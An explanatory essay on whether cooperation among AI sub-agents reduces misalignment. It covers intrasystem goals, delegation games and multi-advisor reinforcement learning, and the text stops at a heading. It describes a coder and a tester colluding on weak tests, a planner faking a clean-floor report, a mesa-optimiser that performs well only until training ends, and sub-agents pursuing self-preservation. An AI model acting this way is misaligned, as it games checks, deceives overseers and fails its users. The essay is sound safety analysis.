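# Decomposed objectives and intrasystem goals: how far cooperation among sub-agents reduces misalignment

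## The claim and the terms it needs

Many AI systems divide a task among several components. A system that writes software, for example, may use one language model to write the code and another to test it. Its builders want a program that works for its users, but that instruction is too broad for either component, so they give the coder the goal of finishing the requested features and the tester the goal of finding faults. The builders value these goals only as means to a working program, and pursuing either one can work against that. The coder can finish features faster by skipping error handling, and the tester can find more faults by reporting trivial ones.

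In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) suggested that goals inside a system can create misalignment, a gap between what the system pursues and what people want from it. They claimed that cooperation reduces this misalignment because agents that cooperate are better at jointly optimising an objective divided among them. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "misalignment" and "cooperation" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

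### Where the claim comes from

The 2022 post is part of a series by Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, on research that might reduce existential risk from AI. One such area is cooperative AI, the study of how to make AI agents better at cooperating with people and with one another. Their main case for it concerns separate AIs, which could band together to restrain one that seeks power. Ten shorter motivations follow, and the claim about divided objectives is the third. It is one sentence long, with no argument or example. The claim is a hypothesis that nobody had tested when they wrote it, and it would be unfair to treat it as a thesis they set out to defend, because they warn early in the post that they do not think every motivation is decisive.

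Later in the post, Woodside and Hendrycks write that when a system breaks its objective into new goals, subsystems arise that optimise those goals, and the new goals can end up steering the system in place of the main one. They call these *intrasystem goals*, meaning goals that exist inside a system because someone broke down or delegated its objective, or because a component learned them in training. A delegated goal can diverge from the main one simply because it leaves out the rest of the task. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined a sub-agent that cares only about stairs while its parent agent is trying to build a house. Woodside and Hendrycks thought that regulating such sub-agents would be a research challenge that would become tractable only with more capable systems. They also gave cooperative AI as a whole their lowest mark for tractability, because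 they thought research on several agents making sequences of decisions was especially hard at the time.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) repeats the worry about intrasystem goals but not the proposal to address it with cooperative AI. The paper files the worry under "emergent functionality", its heading for abilities and objectives that appear without anyone having planned them, and lists anomaly detection and transparency tools as countermeasures. Its section on cooperative AI does not mention intrasystem goals as a motivation. These omissions are a little awkward for the claim, but I would not call them a retraction, since the lists are brief. Hendrycks raises the worry again in a 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, writing that when agents delegate goals to other agents, those goals may be distorted or subverted. An online appendix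 to the book, *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, adds that conflict among such goals may keep an AI system from behaving as a unified agent.

### Sub-agents and what they act on

A *sub-agent* is a component that chooses actions or outputs according to its own goal, reward or instruction. Some sub-agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each situation the program can observe. Others are language-model agents. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when the software around it gives it a task in words, carries out the actions it writes (such as running code or messaging another model), and returns the results for the next step.

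Suppose a system has $n$ sub-agents and sub-agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. Three quantities then matter.

- $G(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the *global objective*, the measure that the builders designed or trained the whole system to raise.
- $g_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the *local objective* of sub-agent $i$, the measure that it in fact acts on.
- $U(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ measures how well the outcome serves what the people responsible for the system want.

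A *decomposed objective* is a $G$ that someone has divided into $g_1,\dots,g_n$. The definition of $g_i$ includes the words "in fact" because the goal a policy learned may differ from the reward or written instruction its builders supplied. If the policy learned some other goal that happened to earn reward in training, an observer has to infer $g_i$ from behaviour.

Defining $U$ requires deciding whose wants count. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates an AI system, from social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society. Here $U$ refers to direct alignment. A company's system could score well on $U$ and still harm the company's neighbours, which would be a further problem.

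*Internal misalignment* exists when a sub-agent's local objective favours an action that lowers the global objective. Written out, with $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the other sub-agents, some action $a_i'$ exists for which

$$g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad\text{and}\quad G(a_i', a_{-i}) < G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

*External misalignment* exists when $G$ or the system's behaviour departs from what the responsible people want, for instance when a change raises $G$ but lowers $U$.

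*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) includes an example in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both pick the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Let $G$ be the average of the two scores. Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it is not), so both take it and $G$ is 3. If they took different roads, $G$ would be 4. This is internal misalignment, because the car on the beach road could then gain a point by switching to the motorway, which would lower $G$ by a point.

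The cars could also take turns on the beach road. Each would then score an average of 4 instead of 3, and $G$ would rise too, without any change to the local objectives. This is roughly the benefit described in the 2022 claim. But if the passengers prefer the sea view to speed, the scores were wrong from the start, and no arrangement between the cars can correct them.

### Two halves of one claim

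The sentence from 2022 therefore conflates two gaps. The local objectives $g_i$ can differ from $G$, and $G$ can differ from $U$. Cooperation acts directly only on the first gap. It can affect the second only through $G$, and that effect is good only where raising $G$ also raises $U$.

Sourbut and colleagues make a similar distinction. They study settings in which several people (the principals) each delegate to their own agent, and they separate problems of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. They prove that solving control is not enough: in some games with two players and two actions each, every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them with perfect competence, yet the principals' loss in the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which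 no agent gains by changing only its own action.) This gives the first half of the 2022 claim some theoretical support, since it shows that conflict between agents can be harmful even when each serves its principal faithfully. The result applies imperfectly to sub-agents, because the agents in these games serve different people instead of dividing up one objective. Sourbut and colleagues also conclude that good outcomes in general require solving both problems, so cooperation alone is not enough either.

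The software system shows how one half can hold without the other. Suppose $G$ is the percentage of tests that the finished program passes, and consider some invented numbers. While the coder and the tester work against each other, the program passes 60% of its tests and is worth 50 to its users. If they help each other and the tester keeps the tests demanding, it passes 90% and is worth 90. If they settle on weak tests instead, it passes 100% and is worth 40. Two sub-agents that cooperate perfectly on $G$ will choose the weak tests.

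One can split the users' total loss accordingly. Let $a$ be what the system actually does, $a^G$ the joint action that is best by $G$, and $a^U$ the one that is best by $U$. Then

$$U(a^U) - U(a) = \big[U(a^U) - U(a^G)\big] + \big[U(a^G) - U(a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from aiming at $G$, which better cooperation on $G$ does not reduce. The second is what people would gain if the sub-agents cooperated fully on $G$. In the example, $90 - 50 = 50 + (-10)$. The second bracket is negative, so users are slightly better off with the coder and tester in conflict than they would be if the two cooperated fully.

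Weak tests are a case of what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls reward hacking, where an easy solution formally maximises the designer's written objective but perverts its intent. Sub-agents engage in *collusion* when they arrive at such a solution together, against the interests of the people they serve. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves list the objection that cooperation is too close to collusion to be worth pursuing.

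Cooperation among sub-agents also seems unable to fix some misalignment. Woodside and Hendrycks count learned goals among intrasystem goals, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes the basic case, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may not match the one it was meant to serve. The paper calls its analysis speculative. But if such a system contains only one optimiser, and that optimiser has the wrong goal, there is no second agent for it to cooperate with.

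### Cooperation and coordination

*Coordination* means that sub-agents with the same goal choose actions that fit together. It fails if the coder and the tester both care only about a working program, but the tester writes its tests for last week's version of the code. *Cooperation* means that sub-agents act to raise the global objective when their local objectives could lead them to do otherwise. It fails if the tester sends the coder many trivial reports because it gets credit for each one.

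In *Cooperation as a Black Box*, Nandi and Eliott (2025) collect definitions of cooperation from work on multi-agent systems and find that they are inconsistent. Some researchers use the word for agents that share information or learned policies, others for agents that voluntarily enter a relationship to achieve a goal that the system sets. In much work, "fully cooperative" means only that all the agents have the same utility function. Nandi and Eliott worry most that observers mistake well-coordinated agents for morally aligned ones when training only maximised a shared score. They decline to propose definitions, so this report's definitions above are working ones, and other authors will use the words differently.

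The difference matters for the 2022 claim. If every $g_i$ equals $G$, internal misalignment is impossible by definition, because no action can raise one and lower the other. An experiment that starts from identical goals can therefore show that the agents coordinate well, but not that cooperation overcame a conflict between them. It may still help evaluate a different remedy, giving every sub-agent the shared score instead of a local one, if someone compares the two arrangements.

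The opposite danger is that the claim becomes true by definition, as it does if "cooperation" just means acting to raise $G$. To make the claim falsifiable, one has to name a method for making sub-agents cooperate and ask whether it works.

### What would count as evidence

One such method is *joint training*, in which several sub-agents train together on a shared result, each adapting to the others. One problem with this method is *credit assignment*, or working out how much each sub-agent contributed to the result. A sub-agent that earns the same reward whether or not it helped learns little from it.

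The first half of the claim gains support if such a method raises $G$ in a system whose local objectives conflicted, and if actions that serve $g_i$ but lower $G$ become rarer. A rise in $G$ alone is weak evidence, because $G$ will also rise if the sub-agents have merely become more skilled. For this reason, Sourbut and colleagues separate alignment from capability and require that their measures of the two can vary independently. If $G$ stays flat or falls while the sub-agents remain as capable as before, that counts against the claim. It also helps to compare the team with one agent working on the undivided objective, because a cooperative team that only matches that agent has just repaired damage caused by dividing the objective.

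Testing the second half of the claim requires a measure of $U$ that was not used in training, such as the judgement of people who did not design the reward, or a separate safety test. If $G$ and $U$ both rise, cooperation has reduced misalignment in the sense most people care about, at least on that task. If $G$ rises while $U$ stays the same or falls, cooperation has made the system more unified but no better for the people it serves. Many studies report only $G$, so they do not test the second half, however large the gain in $G$.

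Language models allow an easier check that needs no access to any agent's reward. Researchers give the same task to a single model and to a team of its copies, then compare their safety or ethics scores. The difference is the *single-vs-team gap*. Because the copies are identical, a worse team score must come from how they interact or the roles they were given, rather than from an added member that behaves badly. One possible explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which team members fail to act on a harm that each would have acted on alone.

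## Why a sub-agent's goal can displace the main goal

A sub-agent's goal necessarily covers only part of the main task, so the sub-agent can raise its own score in ways that harm the parts its goal omits. When that happens, its goal has displaced the main one.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term *subsystem alignment* for the task of preventing this, which means making sure that the parts of an agent do not work against each other or optimise for goals nobody intended. The paper, by two MIRI researchers, is an informal survey of open problems and reports no experiments, so its examples show how a conflict could arise but provide little evidence of how often one does.

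### What the stairs leave out

The house-building agent mentioned earlier, with a sub-agent whose only goal concerns the stairs, is their example. Suppose this sub-agent scores each design by how wide, gentle and sturdy the staircase is. It could do its task well by choosing the highest-scoring design and still fill the living room with stairs, because its score has no term for that room.

Demski and Garrabrant want the subgoal to point back to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cares about stairs only in the context of houses. But considering that context makes the task bigger. If a house had six parts and ten possible designs for each, there would be a million complete houses, but someone who designed each part separately would have only 60 designs to examine. A stairs sub-agent that judged every staircase by the best house that could be built around it would have to search through the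 other five parts as well, which again makes a million combinations. The system would then contain a second house-building system, and dividing the task would have saved no work.

Architects can give the stairs to a separate designer by fixing a few numbers in advance, such as the height between floors and the size of the opening. The designer can then ignore the rest of the house, as long as those numbers cover everything that matters. If the future owner uses a wheelchair and nobody tells the designer, the staircase can meet every requirement and still be the wrong thing to build. Similarly, a language model working on a narrow sub-task for a team may not see the purpose of the whole job. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks writes that breaking down a goal can distort it because the original may not be the sum of its parts.

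A person may set the main goal while an AI system chooses the subgoals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent described an AI system that was working toward a larger human goal, such as migrating a database, and pursued a subtask from a checklist it had written for itself. The respondent argued that the subtask was still the AI's goal and still conflicted with a human one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise warns that an agent given a goal by a person may choose a plan with a subgoal that the person would disapprove of.

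Cooperation helps with lost information only if it includes communication. A stairs sub-agent whose only goal was a good house would still build the wrong staircase if it had not been told about the wheelchair.

### A planner that gains from false beliefs

Even when a subgoal is well described, the wider system must still check whether the sub-agent has achieved it. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a subsystem to do a task, rather than just convince the wider system that it is doing it, without giving it the entire main goal.

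They illustrate this with an agent that has two parts. One forms beliefs and aims only to make them accurate. The other makes plans and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. In a cleaning robot, for example, the planner would succeed when the belief-forming part reports a clean floor. The planner can get that report by cleaning or, with less effort, by covering the camera. If the planner is capable enough to find the second option and the belief-forming part is not capable enough to notice, the floor stays dirty but is reported as clean.

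Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and concede that treating the two parts as separate agents is not particularly realistic. One reader of the essay pointed out that the belief-forming part would be much harder to fool if it could observe the agent's actions, since it would then know about the camera. Another noted that a belief-forming part can also do damage. In a medical system, it might favour repeating a treatment with very uncertain effects because the patients' reactions would be highly informative.

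The example still supports the case for *robustness to relative scale*, which a design has if it does not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this property. One network produces imitations, usually images, while a second learns to tell them from real examples. If either becomes too strong, training can fail because the other no longer gets a useful signal. Similarly, a coder and a tester that check each other effectively today might stop doing so if only the coder is upgraded. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong account of why it always can.

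### Effects that no local score counts

Sub-agents can have all the information they need, and report it honestly, and still lower the global objective. This happens when one sub-agent's actions affect another and its own score leaves those effects out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives an example from the United States government. In 2010 the Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese, to support the dairy industry, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, and therefore less cheese. Each campaign counteracted the other.

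In a small game, two sub-agents, A and B, each choose between their own work and shared work. Own work earns 3 points for the sub-agent that does it. Shared work earns 1 point for the sub-agent that does it and 3 for the other. The global objective $G$ is the total number of points both sub-agents earn.

| | B does own work | B does shared work |
|---|---|---|
| **A does own work** | A 3, B 3, total 6 | A 6, B 1, total 7 |
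| **A does shared work** | A 1, B 6, total 7 | A 4, B 4, total 8 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A scores 2 points more by doing its own work, whatever B does (3 instead of 1 if B does its own work, 6 instead of 4 if B does shared work). The same holds for B, so both do their own work and score 3 points each, for a total of 6. If both did shared work, they would score 4 points each, for a total of 8.

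If A's score is instead the total, A switches to shared work. Switching lowers A's old score by 2 points but raises B's by 3, so the total rises by 1 whatever B does. B, scored the same way, switches for the same reason.

The conflict has a simple general condition. Let own work earn $a$ for the sub-agent that does it, and let shared work earn $b$ for that sub-agent and $c$ for the other. The local score favours own work when $a > b$, and the total favours shared work when $b + c > a$. The two disagree when

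$$b < a < b + c.$$

In the example, this is $1 < 3 < 4$. The local score omits $c$, the effect on the other sub-agent. If $c$ were below 2, own work would also be better for the total. A sub-agent can prefer shared work without valuing the other's points as highly as its own. If it gives them a weight of $v$, shared work is worth $1 + 3v$ to it, which exceeds the 3 from own work once $v$ is above two thirds.

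The 2022 claim is strongest for conflicts of this kind. The builders only have to make each sub-agent's score reflect its effect on the others, without discovering a hidden goal or passing on a long description of the main task. Researchers have designed rewards that do this for whole teams. But a higher total score benefits people only if the scores measure what those people want, as in the example of the coder and tester that settle on weak tests.

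The game is also easier than many real tasks, because shared work increases the total whatever the other sub-agent does. Hendrycks describes a seminar that everyone wants to be lively, but that people attend only if enough others do. A few absences lead to more, and the seminar ends although nobody wanted it to. Giving every sub-agent the same goal does not prevent this, because they can still fail to coordinate.

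### Competition for resources and survival

A company's departments exist to help it earn money. In Hendrycks's account, each department also has an incentive to preserve itself and to make the rest of the company depend on it, and some gain enough power to impair the company. Here the sub-agent's goal omits part of the main goal and also adds to it, because a department needs a budget and staff whatever its task is.

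The slogan for this tendency, "Intrasystem Goals Come First", is older than its use in AI safety. It comes from *Systemantics*, John Gall's humorous book on why large systems fail. In the 1977 edition, it follows the axiom that systems develop goals of their own the instant they come into being. Gall's example is the United Nations, which he says suspended its work on drought, détente and desert oil for a whole day to debate whether its employees should keep flying first class. Woodside and Hendrycks use the phrase a little differently, for the goals of a system's parts. Gall means the goals of the system itself, above all its own survival, which he separates from both the designer's stated purpose and what the system really does. The United Nations example fits either meaning, but it is a joke about bureaucracy and hardly evidence for a law.

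Biology offers better-documented cases. People delegate some of their digestion to gut bacteria, which get food and a place to live in return, but keeping the host comfortable is not the bacteria's goal. When antibiotics kill off their competitors, the survivors can multiply out of control and cause diarrhoea. Differing goals do not fully explain this harm, because competition had kept each kind of bacteria in check until the antibiotics disrupted it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also cites conflict within genomes, where some parts become antagonistic to others.

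In his textbook, Hendrycks explains such cases by natural selection, which he argues can operate outside biology. Natural selection requires variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. He argues that conflict arises inside a system when the interests of the information being copied clash with those of the entity that carries it, and that this conflict could distort an AI system's goals even when people have specified them correctly.

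A builder who keeps the best-scoring sub-agents and replaces the rest would meet all of these conditions, and the game above shows what could follow. Suppose half of a large population does its own work and half does shared work. They meet in random pairs, and the builder copies each sub-agent in proportion to its local score. Those doing their own work average 4.5 points, those doing shared work average 2.5, and the population averages 3.5. The textbook uses the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait $z$ changes between generations:

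$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z) + E_\omega(\Delta z).$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of copies a sub-agent leaves relative to the average, and the last term covers changes that occur during copying. Let $z$ be 1 for own work and 0 for shared work, and assume that copying is exact, so the last term is zero. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{4.5}{3.5} - \tfrac12 = \tfrac17.$$

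After one round, the proportion of sub-agents doing their own work has risen from 50% to about 64%, and the average pair's total has fallen from 7 to about 6.7. Cooperative sub-agents raise the total, but this copying rule removes them. If the builder instead copied whole pairs in proportion to their totals, the proportion doing shared work would rise to about 54%. Cooperation can therefore be unstable unless whoever selects the sub-agents also selects on the shared result.

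The comparison with biology is limited because the components of most AI systems, unlike gut bacteria, do not reproduce on their own. An engineer or an automated process has to copy them. Hendrycks suggests that sub-agents might also pursue self-preservation or influence for their own sake and try to overpower the agents they depend on. He infers this possibility from other kinds of systems, using examples of people and organisms.

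Some researchers doubt that internal conflict is always a fault. Hendrycks counts a person who wants to be healthy and also wants ice cream as a case of it. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, notes that people hold many conflicting goals at once and have complex ways of regulating them, and argues that an artificial system with this structure may be more stable and safer. A goal that opposes the main one could restrain it. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI with a primary goal and a separate safety goal may find loopholes in the safety goal to satisfy the primary one, unless the safety goal is perfect. Muraven's proposal seems most plausible where the restraining goal's resistance to exploitation roughly matches the main goal's strength, so relative scale matters here too.

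### Goals that arise in training

Demski and Garrabrant think subsystem alignment might not be very difficult for parts that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. They worry more about goals that nobody wrote down. At some point the designer can't divide a problem any further and has to search for a solution by trial and error, as machine learning does. If the search is powerful enough, the solution it finds may itself be an optimiser.

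*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the original search the *base optimiser* and the optimiser it finds a *mesa-optimiser*. Suppose the base optimiser selects for making pizza. The mesa-optimiser may have the objective of kneading dough and chopping ingredients. That objective has to help with pizza on the examples the base optimiser checks, or training would have discarded it. It also has to be simpler than the original objective, because repeating the whole search would be pointless. The result is likely to resemble a good rule of thumb. The trade-off is the same as in the stairs example, except that no architect decided what to leave out.

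A difference between a sub-agent's goal and the main goal can stay hidden in training. If every training kitchen starts with flour and water, a system that values kneading makes good pizza. In a kitchen that buys ready-made dough, the same system might knead the dough until it is ruined. Demski and Garrabrant expect conditions after training always to differ somewhat from conditions during it, and think a capable mesa-optimiser may notice a slight difference and exploit it for its own objective. They compare this with evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things.

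A future, more capable mesa-optimiser might realise that it is being trained. It could then perform well on the base objective purely so that training keeps it, while looking for signs that training has ended. Demski and Garrabrant take this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it a treacherous turn. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a related argument about future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that may surpass people at many critical tasks. They argue that such systems could act deceptively to get higher reward, and could learn misaligned goals, if developers train them like today's most capable models.

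Learned goals are harder to correct through cooperation than badly chosen scores. In the game with A and B, the builder could remove the conflict by changing what each sub-agent was scored on. With a learned goal, the builder controls the training score but not the goal. Joint training can still favour sub-agents that help one another in the situations it covers. But in those situations, a sub-agent that values something correlated with the shared result will look as cooperative as one that values the result itself.

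### Whether this is ordinary proxy error

A machine-learning engineer who read Demski and Garrabrant's essay objected that all engineers work with proxies, measures that stand in for the true goal. Every proxy is somewhat wrong, the engineer said, and engineers routinely handle this by limiting what a component can affect. One of the engineer's own models only chose which items to show a user. Even if a superhuman AI replaced it, the engineer argued, not much could go wrong as long as the output stayed the same. Another reader added that a subgoal can come with a time limit or a restricted set of actions, much as a person tries to write a good essay without rechecking every word forever.

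How likely a proxy is to mislead a sub-agent depends on how thoroughly the sub-agent searches for high scores. Suppose a score for staircases is accurate on 999 designs out of 1,000, and the best of these gets 90 points. The remaining design is worthless, but a mistake in the formula gives it 100. The average error over all the designs is a tenth of a point, and an engineer who checks a random sample will probably find nothing wrong. A sub-agent that tries ten designs at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 1% chance of choosing the worthless design. A sub-agent that examines all 1,000 with the same formula chooses it every time. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about mesa-optimisers, which can respond to the choice of proxy in a way that makes the proxy a bad one.

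They also doubt that testing can settle the matter. In their toy problem, someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, and printing 0 even once is a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the code, so the only test is to watch the output. Let $W_p$ be the time before program $p$ first prints 0, and let $BB(L)$ be the largest $W_p$ among all programs of length $L$ that eventually print 0. To be completely sure about a random program of that length, a tester has to watch it print $BB(L)$ ones. $BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all the programs does not help, because the number of programs grows only exponentially, and $BB(L)$ divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

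That argument concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, but engineers seldom demand certainty or deal with arbitrary programs. It also doesn't answer the objection about limited outputs. If a sub-agent can only choose which items to show, a better search cannot make it do anything else. Limited outputs give less protection as the outputs get richer, and a sub-agent that runs code or sends instructions to other sub-agents has many possible outputs that its designers never considered. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the alternative of searching over ways to make stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs. They fear that powerful optimisers found by search would have an incentive to become agents anyway. For a component with modest abilities and a narrow output, though, the engineer's view seems right, and ordinary limits may do more good than trying to make the component cooperative.

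## One agent with a separate learner for each reward

Sub-agents can combine badly even when their outputs are very limited. In one reinforcement-learning design, each sub-agent outputs only numbers, and the sub-agents' rewards add up exactly to the global objective. The agent as a whole can still wait forever while better actions are available.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) build one agent out of several learners, each with its own reward. A delivery robot might have one learner for speed and another for battery charge. Each learner estimates how much of its own reward will follow from each available action. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and takes the one with the highest total. The learners share one body and one stream of actions, whereas other methods divide a value among several agents that each choose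 their own actions.

### Two ways to estimate the value of an action

The estimates are called *action-values*, or Q-values. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, the action-value for learner $k$ is

$$Q_k^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{k,t}\right],$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is the learner's reward after $t$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total reward at each step is the sum of the learners' rewards.

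A learner improves its estimate a little after every step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner receives $r_k$, and the next state is $s'$. With *Q-learning*, the update is

$$Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. With *Sarsa*, it is

$$Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a')\right],$$

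where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The rules differ only in what they assume about the next action. Q-learning assumes that it will be the best one for learner $k$. That is reasonable for a learner that controls the agent, but here the arbitrator chooses the action.

### Dollars and euros

Suppose one learner counts dollars, the other counts euros, and the two currencies are worth the same. The agent can go Left for 1 dollar, Right for 1 euro, or Up for 0.6 of each, and each of these moves ends the game. It can also Wait, which pays nothing and leaves it where it was. The discount factor is 0.9.

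| Action | Dollar learner | Euro learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wait, with Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, with Sarsa and Up next | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

With Q-learning, the dollar learner values Wait at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will go Left on the next turn. The euro learner also values Wait at 0.9, because it assumes the agent will go Right. The agent can't do both, but the arbitrator adds the two estimates and gets 1.8, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed on the next turn, so the agent waits again and never earns anything.

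With Sarsa, both learners estimate the value of the policy the agent actually follows. If the agent goes Up after waiting, each learner values Wait at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The total of 1.08 is less than the 1.2 for going Up immediately, so the agent goes Up.

Sarsa would also free an agent that was already stuck. If the learners started with the Q-learning estimates and switched to Sarsa with $\alpha = 1$, each further wait would multiply the total for Wait by 0.9, taking it from 1.8 to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31 and 1.18. After four waits, Up would have the highest total.

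The example also shows an advantage of having the learners report numbers instead of recommending actions. Up is neither learner's first choice, so an arbitrator that received only their first choices would never select it.

The agent waited because each learner had an *illusion of control*, estimating future rewards as if it would choose the next action. A badly divided reward was not the cause, since the rewards in this game sum exactly to the global objective. The dollar learner's objective favours Left over Up, which is internal misalignment, but the arbitrator can weigh that preference against the euro learner's. Neither local objective favours waiting for ever, because waiting earns no dollars or euros.

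This gives some narrow support to the first half of the 2022 claim. Switching to Sarsa raises the global objective from 0 to 1.2, even though each learner still values only its own currency. The improvement comes from more accurate estimates, which now account for a decision that depends on both learners.

### When the parts add up

If all the learners evaluate the same policy, their estimates add up correctly, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

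$$\sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Q-learning breaks this equality because each learner evaluates its own preferred policy. For any next state,

$$\sum_k \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a').$$

If we consider only the actions in the game that give a reward, the left side is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 1.2. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every learner. Otherwise, the left side is an overestimate.

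Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every learner uses Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they use Q-learning. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related result for learners that each evaluate the arbitrator's highest-scoring action. The sum of these learners' estimates satisfies an equation whose only solution is the optimal values for the total reward.

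The proof requires the separate rewards to add up to the total reward, a common discount factor, and learners that all observe the full state. Sarsa also needs enough exploration, because it cannot learn the value of actions the agent never tries.

Requiring every learner to observe the full state removes much of the benefit of dividing the task, which is that each learner can ignore most of the state. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, while a food learner that ignores the wolf has to distinguish only 625. But the food learner can't tell when the wolf will make the rabbit run away from the food, so it can't fully predict the agent's next action. Laroche and colleagues had no guarantee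 that such learners would converge, although all of their experiments did.

The rewards must also be on comparable scales. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, a Sarsa version of the rabbit settled at a lower score, measured by food found and time survived. The same thing happens in the currency game if the euro learner counts in cents. Going Right then scores 100 and going Up scores 0.6 + 60 = 60.6, so the agent goes Right and misses the better combination. Sarsa would be maximising the sum correctly, but the sum would no longer measure what the builder wanted. More accurate estimates would not fix this external misalignment.

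Simpkins and Isbell's solution was an arbitrator that learns which sub-agent should decide in each state, using a separate reward for the agent's overall goal. It therefore never adds up the sub-agents' values, and its performance did not fall when Simpkins and Isbell changed the wolf learner's scale. However, someone still has to write a good reward for the overall goal.

### Multi-advisor learning

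Laroche and colleagues called the learners "advisors" and compared three assumptions an advisor can make about the agent's future actions. An *egocentric* advisor assumes the agent will maximize that advisor's reward, as in Q-learning. An *agnostic* advisor assumes the agent will act at random. An *empathic* advisor predicts the action the arbitrator will choose.

They showed that egocentric advisors can trap an agent in what they call an attractor. Their simplest example resembles the currency game without Up. In another, an agent has a wall on one side and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric total is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.36 for moving towards a fruit and 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 for bumping into the wall, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. A rule for breaking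 ties between equally good fruits would not help, because bumping into the wall has a higher total than moving towards any of them.

A lower discount factor removes this trap because it makes delayed rewards worth less. In the fruit example, the agent moves if the factor is below 0.5. Some tasks have no attractors at any discount factor. One example is scheduling in which each advisor tracks one job's progress and the worst an action can do to that job is delay it by one turn.

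Agnostic advisors avoid attractors too, since they all evaluate the same random policy. But they are too cautious. They would rate crossing a bridge as dangerous because someone moving at random might fall off, even if the agent would walk straight across.

Laroche and colleagues tested all three on Pac-Boy, a maze game with about 37 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. A fruit earned 1 point and touching a ghost cost 10. They gave each fruit and each ghost its own advisor, so about 40 were active at the start of a game. The results largely matched the theory:

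- Egocentric advisors with a discount factor of 0.9 sent Pac-Boy to the centre of the maze, where he stayed until a ghost came close. They scored barely better than a simple learner with one undivided objective.
- Agnostic advisors did better, but they avoided the ghosts so strongly that Pac-Boy rarely ate all the fruit.
- Empathic advisors came close to the best possible play after 10 of the 50 rounds of training, although each saw only part of the game.

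Egocentric advisors with a discount factor of 0.4 did equally well, trained slightly faster and finished games about 20 turns sooner, so an accurate forecast was not the only remedy. But because of their short horizon, these advisors could no longer detect distant fruits when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards. The empathic advisors performed better even when their rewards had a hundred times as much noise variance.

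### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

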